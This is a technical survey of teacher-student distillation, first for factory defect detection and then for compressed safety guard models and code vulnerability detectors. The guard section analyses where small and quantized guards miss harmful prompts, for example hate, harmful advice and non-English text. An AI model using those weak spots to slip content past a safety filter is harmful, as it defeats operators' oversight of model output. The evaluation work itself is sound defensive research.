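At the LHC, engineers use distillation to shrink a finished detector, so they want the student to copy its teacher closely. Many factory inspection systems instead keep both networks and use the mismatch between their outputs as the anomaly score. The student learns to copy the teacher from defect-free images only, so the mismatch should be large on a scratched or broken part. If the student also copies the teacher on a defective part, the score stays low and the defect passes inspection.

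### From two networks to an alarm

The approach suits factories because defects are rare, while images of good parts are easy to collect. The teacher is usually a network that has already learned to recognize everyday objects in ImageNet. It turns an image $I$ into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one region. If $T(I)$ and $S(I)$ are the teacher's and student's features, with $C$ numbers at each position $(w,h)$, a common anomaly score for that position is

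$$M_{w,h} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(T(I)_{c,w,h}-S(I)_{c,w,h}\big)^2.$$

The largest value on the grid can serve as the score for the whole image, and the grid also shows the inspector where the defect is.

In *Uninformed Students* (2019), an early version of this design, the teacher and student have identical architectures. Each feature depends on a square region of the image, called its receptive field, that is 17, 33 or 65 pixels wide. The smallest receptive field worked well for outlining a small scratch on a capsule.

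### A student that copies too much

A small example shows how a perfect fit on good parts can leave a student blind. Suppose the teacher receives two numbers and returns them unchanged, so that $T(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,x_2)$, and every good part has $x_2=0$. A linear student that fits these parts perfectly must have the form

$$S(x_1,x_2) = (x_1 + a\,x_2,\; b\,x_2),$$

but $a$ and $b$ can have any value, because they have no effect when $x_2=0$. On a defect at $(1,2)$, the squared mismatch is

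$$(2a)^2+(2b-2)^2 = 4a^2+4(1-b)^2.$$

With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the student returns $(x_1,x_2)$ and the mismatch is 0. With $a=b=0$, it returns $(x_1,0)$ and the mismatch is 4. The training loss is zero in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to identify the student that misses the anomaly. Further training doesn't help either, because $x_2$ is zero in every training example and ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves $a$ and $b$ at their starting values.

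Now suppose the student is smaller and must pass its input through a single number, which gives its matrix rank one. Its determinant is $b$, so $b$ must be 0, and the mismatch is $4a^2+4$, which is at least 4. The smaller student always detects this defect because it cannot copy the second number.

The rank-one student has an advantage only if good parts vary in just one direction. If they varied in both, it couldn't copy all of them and would raise false alarms. Even with one direction, it can miss defects along that direction. For example, if good parts have $x_1$ between 0 and 1, a defect at $(5,0)$ has a mismatch of 0 for both students, since each returns $(5,0)$.

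Nonlinear networks can over-generalize in the same way. Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, trained small networks to match a teacher over a limited range of a single input. A student with one hidden layer, like the teacher, gave outputs similar to the teacher's outside that range too. A student with three hidden layers diverged from the teacher there, so it would have been the better detector in this test.

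Batzner, Heckler and König (2024) observed in *EfficientAD* that adding training images of good parts can also make detection worse, because the student can get better at imitating the teacher on defects. But with too few images, the student may not learn everything that good parts have in common. An engineer who judged students by how closely they copied the teacher on varied images, as in ordinary distillation, would prefer the one that is worse at detecting defects.

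### Reverse distillation and its bottleneck

One remedy, reverse distillation, limits the information that reaches the student. Deng and Li introduced it in 2022. *Revisiting Reverse Distillation for Anomaly Detection* (Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes its three components. The teacher is an encoder that turns the image into features at several levels, from fine detail to overall content. A trainable bottleneck combines and compresses these features. The student is a decoder that rebuilds them from the compressed version in reverse order, starting with overall content. If the compressed version contains only what good parts have in common, the student rebuilds the features of a good part even when the image shows a defect.

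The loss compares the directions of the feature vectors. At each position and level, it is

$$1-\frac{T\cdot S}{\|T\|\,\|S\|},$$

and the same quantity is the anomaly score after training. In the small example, the teacher's output for the defect is $(1,2)$. A student that returns $(1,0)$ gets a score of 0.55, and one that returns $(2,4)$ gets 0, because the length of the vectors doesn't matter.

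The standard benchmark, MVTec AD, covers ten kinds of object and five textures, with 3,629 defect-free training images and 1,725 test images. Reverse distillation averages an AUROC of 98.46% on it for whole images. But Tien and colleagues point out that because the training images show no defects, nothing in the method's training explicitly prevents information about defects from passing through the bottleneck.

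RD++ is a version of reverse distillation that adds layers between the teacher and the bottleneck. One new loss makes the features of different defect-free images more alike. Another trains the added layers to recover normal features from images with artificial noise. The first loss alone raised the average AUROC to 99.33%, and adding the second raised it to 99.44%, so most of the improvement came from making normal features more uniform.

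Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking the Potential of Reverse Distillation for Anomaly Detection* that the teacher can also cause missed defects. If a defect is small and most of the receptive field shows a good surface, the teacher's features may barely change, so even a student that always returned normal features would match them. The paper also attributes some false alarms to the bottleneck, which discards fine detail that the student needs to rebuild the features of good parts.

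Liu and colleagues train the teacher as well as the student. A frozen copy of the original teacher, called the expert, provides normal features for reference. They add artificial defects to good images by filling random shapes with photographs of textures. The teacher learns to differ from the expert inside those shapes and to match it elsewhere, while the student learns to return normal features everywhere. The method also passes detail from the teacher to the student, mainly where their higher-level features agree and a defect is unlikely.

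They tested the steps on MVTec AD with two measures. Average precision for pixels measures how many of the flagged pixels are defective, averaged over different levels of recall:

| Version | AUROC, whole images (%) | Average precision, pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 98.77 | 61.01 |
| Student learns to ignore artificial defects | 98.62 | 61.56 |
| Teacher also learns to react to them | 98.72 | 71.80 |
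| Teacher passes detail to student | 99.22 | 72.37 |

Training the student alone changed little, but training the teacher as well raised average precision by about 10 points. This supports the view that some defects go undetected because the teacher barely reacts to them. But AUROC for whole images did not improve until the last step, so the trained teacher mostly helped locate defects.

Average precision rose from 53.8% to 94.8% on tiles but fell from 54.9% to 48.8% on screws. Artificial defects made from texture photographs may look more like damage to a tile than damage to a screw thread.

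### Different architectures for teacher and student

Rudolph and colleagues give the teacher and student different architectures to prevent the student from copying the teacher. The teacher is a normalizing flow, the kind of reversible network that physicists used as a teacher at the LHC, and the student is an ordinary convolutional network. Both receive features from a third, pretrained network.

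Reversibility matters because an ordinary teacher can give a cracked part and a good part the same output, and the student will then match it on both. A reversible teacher can't do this, because each input must be recoverable from its output. The student isn't reversible and has a different structure, so it is less likely to match the teacher's outputs beyond the training data.

The flow's probabilities could also serve as the anomaly score, as at the LHC, but comparing the student's output with the flow's corrects some of the flow's mistakes. If the flow wrongly gives a good part a low probability, the student can still learn to predict the flow's output for such parts, so the two outputs stay close.

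On MVTec AD, this pair has an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 93.2% for *Uninformed Students*. A test on MVTec 3D-AD, which combines photographs with depth scans, shows the effect of the architecture more directly. These are the AUROCs in percent:

| Detector | Depth only | Photographs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow alone, scored by probability | 82.2 | 69.8 | 90.9 |
| Flow as teacher, identical flow as student | 81.8 | 76.0 | 88.9 |
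| Flow as teacher, deeper flow as student | 81.8 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| Flow as teacher, convolutional student | 83.3 | 88.0 | 93.7 |

On both kinds of data, adding an identical student made the flow's results worse, as one would expect if the student over-generalized. Changing the student's architecture helped most on photographs, where AUROC was 12 points higher than with the identical student. But the convolutional student is also much larger than the flow, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from architecture and how much from size.

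### EfficientAD's loss and penalty

Batzner and colleagues use the same architecture for the teacher and the student and change the training instead. The teacher has only four convolutional layers and receptive fields of 33 by 33 pixels. They train it by ordinary distillation from a much deeper network, so EfficientAD uses distillation twice, first to produce a small teacher and then to train a student whose mistakes reveal defects.

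The student's hard feature loss, $L_{\text{hard}}$, includes only its largest errors in copying the teacher. Let $D_{c,w,h}$ be the squared difference between teacher and student for one feature at one position, and $d$ the 99.9th percentile of these differences. The loss is the average of all $D_{c,w,h}\geq d$, so out of a million differences, only about the largest thousand affect the weights. On pictures of screws lying at different angles, training soon concentrates on the screws because the student already matches the teacher on the background.

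A penalty also discourages imitation on unfamiliar images. At each training step, Batzner and colleagues pick a random ImageNet photograph $P$ and push the student's output for it towards zero:

$$L = L_{\text{hard}} + \frac{1}{CWH}\sum_{c,w,h} S(P)_{c,w,h}^2.$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the feature grid. In the linear example, if the outside input is $(0,1)$, the student outputs $(a,b)$. The penalty is then proportional to $a^2+b^2$, and minimizing it drives $a$ and $b$ to zero, so training selects the student that detects the defect at $(1,2)$. In Pol and colleagues' outlier exposure, by contrast, the student learned to match the teacher on unrelated images.

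Batzner and colleagues averaged AUROC over MVTec AD and two newer collections of factory images, VisA and MVTec LOCO. Without the hard feature loss, the average fell from 95.4% to 94.7%, and without the penalty it fell to 95.0%. These effects are small but unlikely to be chance, because the average varied by only about 0.06 points between five training runs. A stricter cut-off isn't always better. For a wider version of the detector, average AUROC was 94.9% with the ordinary loss, 96.0% with a cut-off at the 99.9th percentile and 95.7% with one at the 99.999th.

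Neither change adds computation after training, and the detector takes 2.2 milliseconds per image on a fast GPU. The asymmetric pair takes 53 milliseconds and *Uninformed Students* takes 75. The networks in *Uninformed Students* have only 1.6 to 2.7 million parameters each, yet one of them takes longer and needs more memory than another network with 31 million. They process the image at full resolution throughout, so they use each weight many more times. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector suits a production line.

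### Normal parts in the wrong place

The methods so far mainly target structural defects, such as scratches, stains and cracks, which change how part of the image looks. In a logical defect, every part looks normal but the arrangement is wrong. A compartment may contain two extra pushpins, a label may be in the wrong place, or two cables may join a pair of connectors that should have one. MVTec LOCO contains both kinds of defect in five product categories.

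A student that works on small patches can miss logical defects even if it has learned its task perfectly. If every patch of a faulty image also occurs somewhere in the training images, such a student matches the teacher on each one, so the anomaly score is zero however the patches are arranged. Reducing the student's capacity doesn't solve this, because the student must match the teacher on those patches to avoid false alarms on good products.

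The detector therefore also needs a component that takes the whole image into account. Zhang, Suganuma and Okatani (2023), in *Contextual Affinity Distillation for Image Anomaly Detection*, keep the student from reverse distillation as a local student and add a global one. Its bottleneck compresses the entire image into a single list of 1,024 numbers. For each position, the global student learns how similar the teacher's features there are to those at every other position. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the teacher's features at positions $i$ and $j$, the targets are the probabilities

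$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\mathcal{T}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\mathcal{T}}},$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a temperature. The student's probabilities use its own features at $i$ and the teacher's at every $j$, and a KL divergence measures the mismatch. A missing or extra object changes these relations across the image.

EfficientAD uses an autoencoder for the same purpose. The autoencoder compresses the whole image into 64 numbers and is trained to rebuild the teacher's features from them. When a second cable is present, it usually fails to rebuild both cables. It also blurs fine patterns on good products, so comparing its output directly with the teacher's would cause false alarms.

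Batzner and colleagues avoid false alarms from the autoencoder's blurring by giving the student a second set of outputs, trained to predict the autoencoder's output. The student learns from good images where the autoencoder normally blurs. It can't predict how the autoencoder will fail on an unfamiliar arrangement, because it receives only small patches and was trained on no such failures. A mismatch between the two networks therefore indicates a logical defect. The detector averages the map of these mismatches with the ordinary teacher–student map, after rescaling both using good validation images so that noise in one does not hide a defect in the other.

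These are AUROCs on MVTec LOCO in percent. The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the last three from Batzner and colleagues, who report almost the same values for *Uninformed Students*:

| Detector | Structural | Logical |
|---|---|---|
| *Uninformed Students* | 88.3 | 66.4 |
| Reverse distillation | 86.7 | 66.9 |
| GCAD, an earlier local and global detector | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| Reverse distillation with a global student | 86.9 | 81.2 |
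| Asymmetric networks | 87.1 | 79.7 |
| EfficientAD, smaller version | 94.1 | 85.8 |
| EfficientAD, larger version | 94.7 | 86.8 |

The global student raised the logical AUROC by 14 points without lowering the structural one. The asymmetric networks have no global component, but they receive each feature's position as an extra input, which may explain part of their advantage over the first two detectors.

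Zhang and colleagues also tested each student alone, measuring how well the detector covered each defect at false-positive rates up to 5%. The local student scored 0.739 on structural defects and 0.474 on logical ones, while the global student scored 0.336 and 0.640. Together they scored 0.754 and 0.707, better than either student alone on both kinds of defect.

A global student doesn't help on every dataset. When Zhang and colleagues separated 37 logical defects from the rest of MVTec AD, adding the global student lowered AUROC from 98.6% to 95.5% on structural defects and from 91.4% to 90.6% on logical ones. It located the logical defects more accurately, but 37 images are too few for a firm conclusion. Fine logical defects also remain difficult. For example, Batzner and colleagues recommend conventional measurement to detect a screw that is two millimetres too long.

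Batzner and colleagues report an average AUROC over three collections. Logical defects count for about a sixth of that average, so a 12-point loss on them would lower it by only 2 points.

### Results going into 2026

By late 2025, the best detectors made almost no errors on MVTec AD but still made many on MVTec LOCO. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (Park, Seo and Kim, 2025) reports AUROCs of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 86.1% on MVTec LOCO. It trains one detector for all the products in a collection, which is harder than training one for each product.

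Their detector also has two students. A decoder student rebuilds the teacher's features to find local defects, and an encoder student predicts the teacher's summary vectors for the whole image. Combining them helped on MVTec LOCO, where the decoder student alone scored 82.5% and the encoder student alone scored 79.2%. On MVTec AD, the decoder student alone already scored 99.6%.

Over-generalization is still a concern in these newer designs. Park and colleagues discuss the "identical shortcut", in which a student learns to pass its input through unchanged and so rebuilds defects as well as good parts. This is the nonlinear counterpart of the student that returns $(x_1,x_2)$. Their decoder follows an earlier detector, Dinomaly, in comparing groups of layers instead of matching every layer, which gives the student less detail to copy. The encoder student matches only the summary vectors for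 the same reason.

Much of the recent progress comes from better teachers. When Park and colleagues replaced the teacher in reverse distillation with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, AUROC rose from 94.6% to 98.4% on MVTec AD and from 73.7% to 81.6% on MVTec LOCO. Their own detector, which uses the same teacher, scored another 4.5 points higher on MVTec LOCO.

Newer detectors aren't better in every respect. Park and colleagues reach 86.0% on MVTec LOCO with a separate detector for each product, but Batzner and colleagues had already reported 90.7% for the larger EfficientAD. The two studies give the same scores for two other detectors, so their figures are probably comparable.

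Small differences near 100% on MVTec AD mean little. Batzner and colleagues found that the published code for one competing method used the test images to determine when to stop training. When they did something similar with EfficientAD, it reached 99.8%, compared with 98.8% and 99.1% for its two versions trained without the test images. That gain is larger than most of the differences between recent methods, and an engineer can't get it without images of future defects.

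### Separating student size from architecture

The linear example suggests that a smaller student should detect more, but experimental results conflict. *Multiresolution Knowledge Distillation for Anomaly Detection* (2020) comes closest to testing this directly. It compares a student as large as the teacher with a more compact one, and the compact student generally did better. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the student in this method has an architecture similar to the teacher's but simpler, and it matches several of the teacher's intermediate layers.

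*Teacher-Student Network for 3D Point Cloud Anomaly Detection with Few Normal Samples* (2022) reports the opposite result for three-dimensional scans: simplifying the student tended to make detection worse. But the method compares two layers only if they have the same dimensions, so the simplified students also had fewer layers to compare with the teacher. Losing those comparisons could explain the result even if size had no effect.

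Rudolph and colleagues varied the number of layer blocks in the student while keeping the teacher and the type of student the same, which isolates the effect of network depth fairly well. With both photographs and depth scans, AUROC rose from 92.8% with one block to 93.7% with four, and then hardly changed up to twelve. However, even the smallest student had 26.0 million parameters and the teacher only 3.8 million, so none of the students was small enough to test whether a lack of capacity prevents imitation.

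Other comparisons change both networks. The larger version of EfficientAD has a wider teacher and a wider student. Reverse distillation improved from 97.9% to 98.5% on MVTec AD when Tien and colleagues used a larger teacher, but the student mirrors the teacher, so it grew too. Zhang and colleagues varied only the width of the global bottleneck, from 512 to 2,048 numbers, and their measure of defect coverage stayed between 0.714 and 0.730. Over that range, a narrower bottleneck gave no clear benefit.

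A cleaner experiment would keep the teacher, the layers compared and the loss the same, and vary only the student's width, from well below the teacher's to well above it. It would also need to record the mismatch separately for good parts, structural defects and logical defects, because a smaller student could increase the mismatch on all three and leave the AUROC unchanged.

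## Compressed language models that flag harmful prompts and vulnerable code

Some language models also work as detectors. A guard model checks whether a prompt asks for something harmful, and a vulnerability detector checks whether code contains a security flaw. Unlike factory detectors, which learn only from good parts, these models train on labelled examples of what they should flag. Their blind spots are therefore the categories of harm, writing styles or languages that the labels cover badly.

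Open guard models often have billions of parameters and can take seconds to check one prompt on an ordinary processor, so engineers have good reason to compress them.

### Small guard models taught by a large one

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models that run without a graphics card. All ten authors are affiliated with Quickium, a Brazilian technology company. The teacher model, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 8B, sorted about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets into safe prompts and seven categories of harm. The student models learned to reproduce its labels.

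The teacher's errors reached the students directly through its labels. If the teacher labelled a harmful prompt safe, the students trained on it as an example of a safe prompt. The teacher ran in 4-bit precision while labelling, so any mistakes caused by quantization also went into the labels. The students never received the teacher's probabilities, so they couldn't pick up its errors through soft targets, as the students of a traffic classifier might.

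For testing, the researchers used 6,361 prompts whose labels come from the benchmarks' own categories and not from the teacher. The clean slice has 1,176 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and the adversarial slice has 3,000 with deliberately difficult wording. A third slice has 600 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful at first sight. The remaining 1,585 prompts served for development. Macro-F1 here is the average F1 over the seven categories of harm, with 95% intervals in brackets:

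| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, clean | Macro-F1, adversarial | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% |
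| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% |
| Word and letter counts | – | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% |

Only the Qwen student writes its verdict as text. The row for word and letter counts shows a simple statistical baseline trained on the same labels.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the students match the teacher on adversarial text because their intervals overlap. This is true of Qwen, DistilBERT and MiniLM, but the baseline and TextCNN are clearly worse. On the clean slice, the teacher is ahead, although its interval overlaps slightly with those of the same three students. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The widths in the table imply that the teacher's 0.053 lead over Qwen is about 2.3 times its standard error,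 so it is probably real. DistilBERT's 0.030 lead on adversarial text is only about 1.8 times its standard error.

These macro-F1 scores also favour a model that flags too many prompts. The clean and adversarial slices contain no harmless prompts, so a model's false alarms on such prompts don't lower its scores there. This helps explain why a baseline that flags a quarter of harmless prompts has the best clean score of any model trained on the teacher's labels.

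### Fewer false alarms and more misses

Qwen's lower false-alarm rate is the study's most prominent result, but it wrongly flagged only six fewer prompts out of 600 than the larger Llama Guard, 23 (3.8%) versus 29 (4.8%). Their intervals, 2.3 to 5.3% and 3.2 to 6.5%, overlap heavily. The intervals separate Qwen only from the smaller Llama Guard, not from both as stated in the paper's conclusion. The larger Llama Guard's false-alarm rate was 6.8% in the earlier run used to select the teacher, and the paper doesn't explain the later drop to 4.8%. The harmless test prompts also come from datasets that supplied training prompts, so although no prompt appears in both sets, the students were trained on similar text.

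Qwen also misses more harmful prompts. If an alarm in any category counts as a block, the totals are:

| Model | Harmful prompts blocked (of 5,761) | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4,241 (73.6%) | 1,520 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,078 (70.8%) | 1,683 | 23 |
| DistilBERT | 4,442 (77.1%) | 1,319 | 62 |

Qwen flags fewer harmful and harmless prompts than the teacher, while DistilBERT flags more of both. Changing a model's threshold alone could have the same effect. The study uses a threshold of 0.5 for every model and does not match false-positive rates, so it can't show which model best separates harmful from harmless prompts.

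In the paper's test, over 98% of the prompts these three models blocked were harmful. That figure depends on the test set having almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If only 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, Qwen would block about 71 of the harmful ones and about 380 harmless ones at the same error rates, so only 16% of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. The true share would probably be higher, since most harmless prompts are easier to classify than those in the test.

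The false-alarm rate of 3.8% was also measured on the full-precision model. The version that answers in 128 milliseconds on a desktop processor stores its weights in 8 bits, which lowers macro-F1 on the clean slice from 0.503 to 0.467. This loss of 0.036 comes on top of the 0.053 gap between teacher and student. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the drop to rounding, which pushed borderline decisions across the threshold. They report neither a false-alarm rate nor category results for the 8-bit version, which is the one an operator would install.

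### Different losses behind similar averages

F1 on the clean slice varies widely between categories:

| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
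| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

Qwen and DistilBERT learned from the same teacher and have almost the same average, but their largest losses are in different categories. Qwen lost 0.142 on self-harm and nothing on harmful advice, while DistilBERT lost 0.013 and 0.107 on the same categories. The student's design therefore seems to affect which category has the largest loss, though categories with 76 or 100 test prompts give noisy results and the table has only one model of each design.

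The two Llama Guards differ even more. Their averages are 0.011 apart, but the smaller one is 0.165 worse on physical harm and 0.121 better on hate and defamation. An operator who swapped them because their averages were close would get a noticeably different filter.

When these models misclassify a harmful prompt, they usually label it safe, so no alarm is raised. The pruned intrusion detector, by contrast, mostly misidentified the type of attack, which still set off an alarm. The guard models most often label hate and defamation as safe, followed by illicit acts.

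### Rebalancing and rare categories

About 68% of the training prompts are safe, and only about 1,300 concern self-harm. A student that never predicted self-harm would be right on almost 99% of the prompts. To counter this, da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave the positive examples of each category $c$ extra weight in the loss:

$$w_c = \min\left(12,\ \sqrt{n_c^-/n_c^+}\right), \qquad L_c = -\big[w_c\, y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

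Here $n_c^+$ and $n_c^-$ are the numbers of prompts inside and outside the category, $y$ is 1 if the teacher assigned the category and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the student's output. For self-harm, the ratio is about 74 to 1, so the weight is about 8.6.

They tested this weighting on TextCNN with a single seed:

| Measure | With rebalancing | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, clean | 0.422 | 0.251 |
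| Macro-F1, adversarial | 0.534 | 0.391 |
| F1, self-harm | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 16.7% | 9.0% |

No other change to the recipe had as large an effect. Adding about 22,000 prompts with non-commercial licences changed clean macro-F1 by 0.005, and removing corrections to the teacher's labels changed it by 0.021. Differences that small mean little, because TextCNN's score differs by 0.029 between the main results (0.451) and this test (0.422).

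Much of the benefit may come from a lower effective threshold. If the teacher would assign the self-harm label to a share $\pi$ of prompts like this one, the output that minimizes the weighted loss is

$$p = \frac{w\pi}{w\pi + 1 - \pi},$$

which reaches 0.5 when $\pi = 1/(1+w)$. Without weighting, the student flags self-harm only if $\pi$ is at least 50%. With a weight of 8.6, about 10% is enough. Removing the weights cut the shares of harmful and harmless prompts blocked by almost the same proportion, 47% and 46%, as a stricter threshold might. An engineer could perhaps recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold for each category in the unweighted network, but the researchers kept all thresholds at 0.5, so they didn't test this.

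A rare category is easy to miss in either case, because its few examples have little influence on the training loss and a threshold shared across categories suits it badly. The extra non-commercial data raised F1 on self-harm by 0.071 and hardly changed the average, which suggests that more examples would help. However, it also raised the false alarm rate from 16.7% to 19.3%.

### Labels that do not come from the teacher

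Suppose a test has 100 prompts that ask for harmful advice, and the teacher and student flag the same 14. If the teacher's labels are used as the right answers, the student's recall is 100%, which hides the 86 prompts that both models miss. Those misses show up only if the labels come from another source, in which case recall is 14% for both.

The numbers in this example are close to those for the whole benchmark, where recall on harmful advice was about 14% and F1 about 0.20 for every model, including the teacher. The models mostly labeled these prompts safe, and sometimes put them in the illicit acts category. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the harmful advice category is badly defined. It covers specialized medical, legal and financial advice, but also other kinds of harm presented as advice. They argue that neither size nor architecture can be responsible, because a network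 with 4 million parameters fails in the same way as one with 8 billion.

But the students learned from the teacher's labels, so their failure is not independent evidence for the researchers' view. They would probably have failed on harmful advice even if the category were perfectly clear, because the teacher had labelled so much of it as safe. The clean slice, where the category contains only specialized advice, supports that view better, because the teacher's F1 there is 0.416, about twice its value on the whole benchmark. Training a student on labels written by people would show how much of the problem comes from the teacher.

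The researchers also found two kinds of error in the training labels because they knew how some of the datasets had been made. The teacher failed to flag many of 1,711 synthetic examples of personal data, and it called some prompts safe in two collections that contain only harmful ones. The researchers corrected most of the labels and dropped 90 prompts they couldn't resolve. Mistakes in the other datasets would have been harder to find.

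The test labels may contain errors, because the researchers mapped each benchmark's categories onto their own seven without checking the result against human judgment. They suggest that such errors would affect all models alike, but a wrongly mapped category could still favour a model that makes the same mistake.

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, used a less independent check. To let a phone run a safe chatbot without a separate guard model, they trained a short list of vectors that is placed before every prompt and makes the chatbot behave as if a guard were checking its answers. Llama Guard 3 1B supervised the training and Llama Guard 3 8B evaluated the answers. If both guards classify a harmful answer as safe, the training permits it and the evaluation counts it as a success.

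Their mathematical guarantee has the same limitation. For a guarded system $p$, a student $q$ and any test function $\phi$ with values between −1 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_q[\phi]\big| \leq 2\,D_{TV}(p,q),$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for completely different behaviour. The bound limits how far the student can depart from the guarded system, including that system's mistakes. Training minimizes the average distance over prompts, and completely different behaviour on a category that makes up 2% of them would add only 0.02.

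### Quantized and pruned guard models

Red Hat AI tested Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, before and after compressing its weights to 4 bits each. It reported results for each of 39 datasets, but not by category of harm. Average recall fell from 57.1% to 56.3%. Recall fell on 28 datasets, rose on eight and stayed the same on three.

The losses seem to be larger for hate speech and stereotypes:

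| Dataset | Recall before | Recall at 4 bits | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust Stereotypes | 41.9% | 37.0% | −4.9 |
| DynaHate | 48.1% | 45.9% | −2.2 |
| HateCheck | 66.7% | 64.9% | −1.8 |
| Hatemoji Check | 47.4% | 45.7% | −1.7 |
| ToxiGen | 31.5% | 30.0% | −1.5 |
| Average of all 39 | 57.1% | 56.3% | −0.8 |

All five fell by more than the average. This hints at a weakness in one category, but the results come from one quantized copy and one calibration sample. Some changes may amount to a single prompt. The largest relative gain, from 42.5% to 45.0% on a set called I-Controversial, would equal one more detection in a set of 40. The figures are also net changes, so they don't show how many detections quantization lost and gained.

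Many weaknesses exist before compression. The full-precision Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% in English and 43% on average in seven other languages, according to a model card published by NVIDIA. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark based on real platforms' safety policies, the standard deviation of a guard model's F1 across categories was typically more than 10 points. Evaluators therefore need the original model's result in each category to tell which weaknesses compression added.

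There is less evidence on how pruning affects individual categories. IBM made its guard model *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* by removing about 30% of a larger model's parameters in several rounds, with retraining along the way. IBM says the model performs competitively on standard benchmarks, but that could be true even if it had become much worse in one category.

### A vulnerability detector with a better F1 and a lower correlation

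An earlier result for code shows how two common scores can lead to different conclusions about the same compressed detector. In *On the Compression of Language Models for Code*, D'Aloisio, Traini and colleagues (2024) trained CodeBERT, a language model for programming languages, to recognize which C functions had a security flaw. The functions came from two open-source projects, and 2,732 of them served as the test set. The researchers then compared CodeBERT with compressed alternatives.

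Let TP be the number of vulnerable functions a model flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of safe functions it flags, and TN the number it correctly passes. The two scores are

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \qquad MCC = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions, around 0 for random ones and −1 if every prediction is wrong. It uses all four counts in the confusion matrix, including true negatives (TN), which F1 leaves out.

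With distillation, F1 rose by 3.1% while MCC fell by 10.1%. The published scores imply roughly these counts:

| Model | Vulnerable, flagged (TP) | Vulnerable, missed (FN) | Safe, flagged (FP) | Safe, passed (TN) | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 596 | 659 | 352 | 1,125 | 0.541 | 0.247 |
| Distilled model | 661 | 594 | 455 | 1,022 | 0.558 | 0.222 |
| CodeBERT, 20% pruned | 255 | 1,000 | 86 | 1,391 | 0.319 | 0.219 |

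The distilled model catches 65 more vulnerable functions and raises 103 more false alarms, so 39% of its 168 additional alarms are correct. F1 rises whenever this share is above half the current F1, which is 27% here. The numerator of MCC rises only if the share is above the proportion of vulnerable functions in the test set, which is about 46%. Since 39% is between the two limits, F1 rose and MCC fell. The additional alarms were less accurate than random flagging would have been. A program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.63, higher than all three models.

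Pruning 20% of the weights lowered MCC by 11.3%, about as much as distillation did, but it reduced the number of alarms, whereas distillation increased it. The pruned model catches only about 20% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 47% for CodeBERT and 53% for the distilled model. MCC alone does not show this difference. D'Aloisio and colleagues did not retrain the network after pruning, and resetting its threshold might have recovered many of the lost detections. Quantization to 8 bits changed F1 and MCC by less than 3% each, while quantization to 4 bits lowered F1 by 4.4% and MCC by 8.5%.

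The distilled model is DistilBERT, an existing small version of the general language model BERT. To save computing time, the researchers trained it directly on the labelled functions instead of distilling CodeBERT. Its extra false alarms may therefore come from its different pretraining rather than its size.

The counts also don't show whether the distilled model's 661 detections include the 596 that CodeBERT made, or which types of flaw each model recognizes. *LPASS* (2025), a later study of compressed vulnerability detectors, describes the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of these types. Sorting the lost and gained detections by that list would show whether a compressed model had stopped recognizing one type of flaw.

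## Searching for inputs on which the original and compressed models disagree

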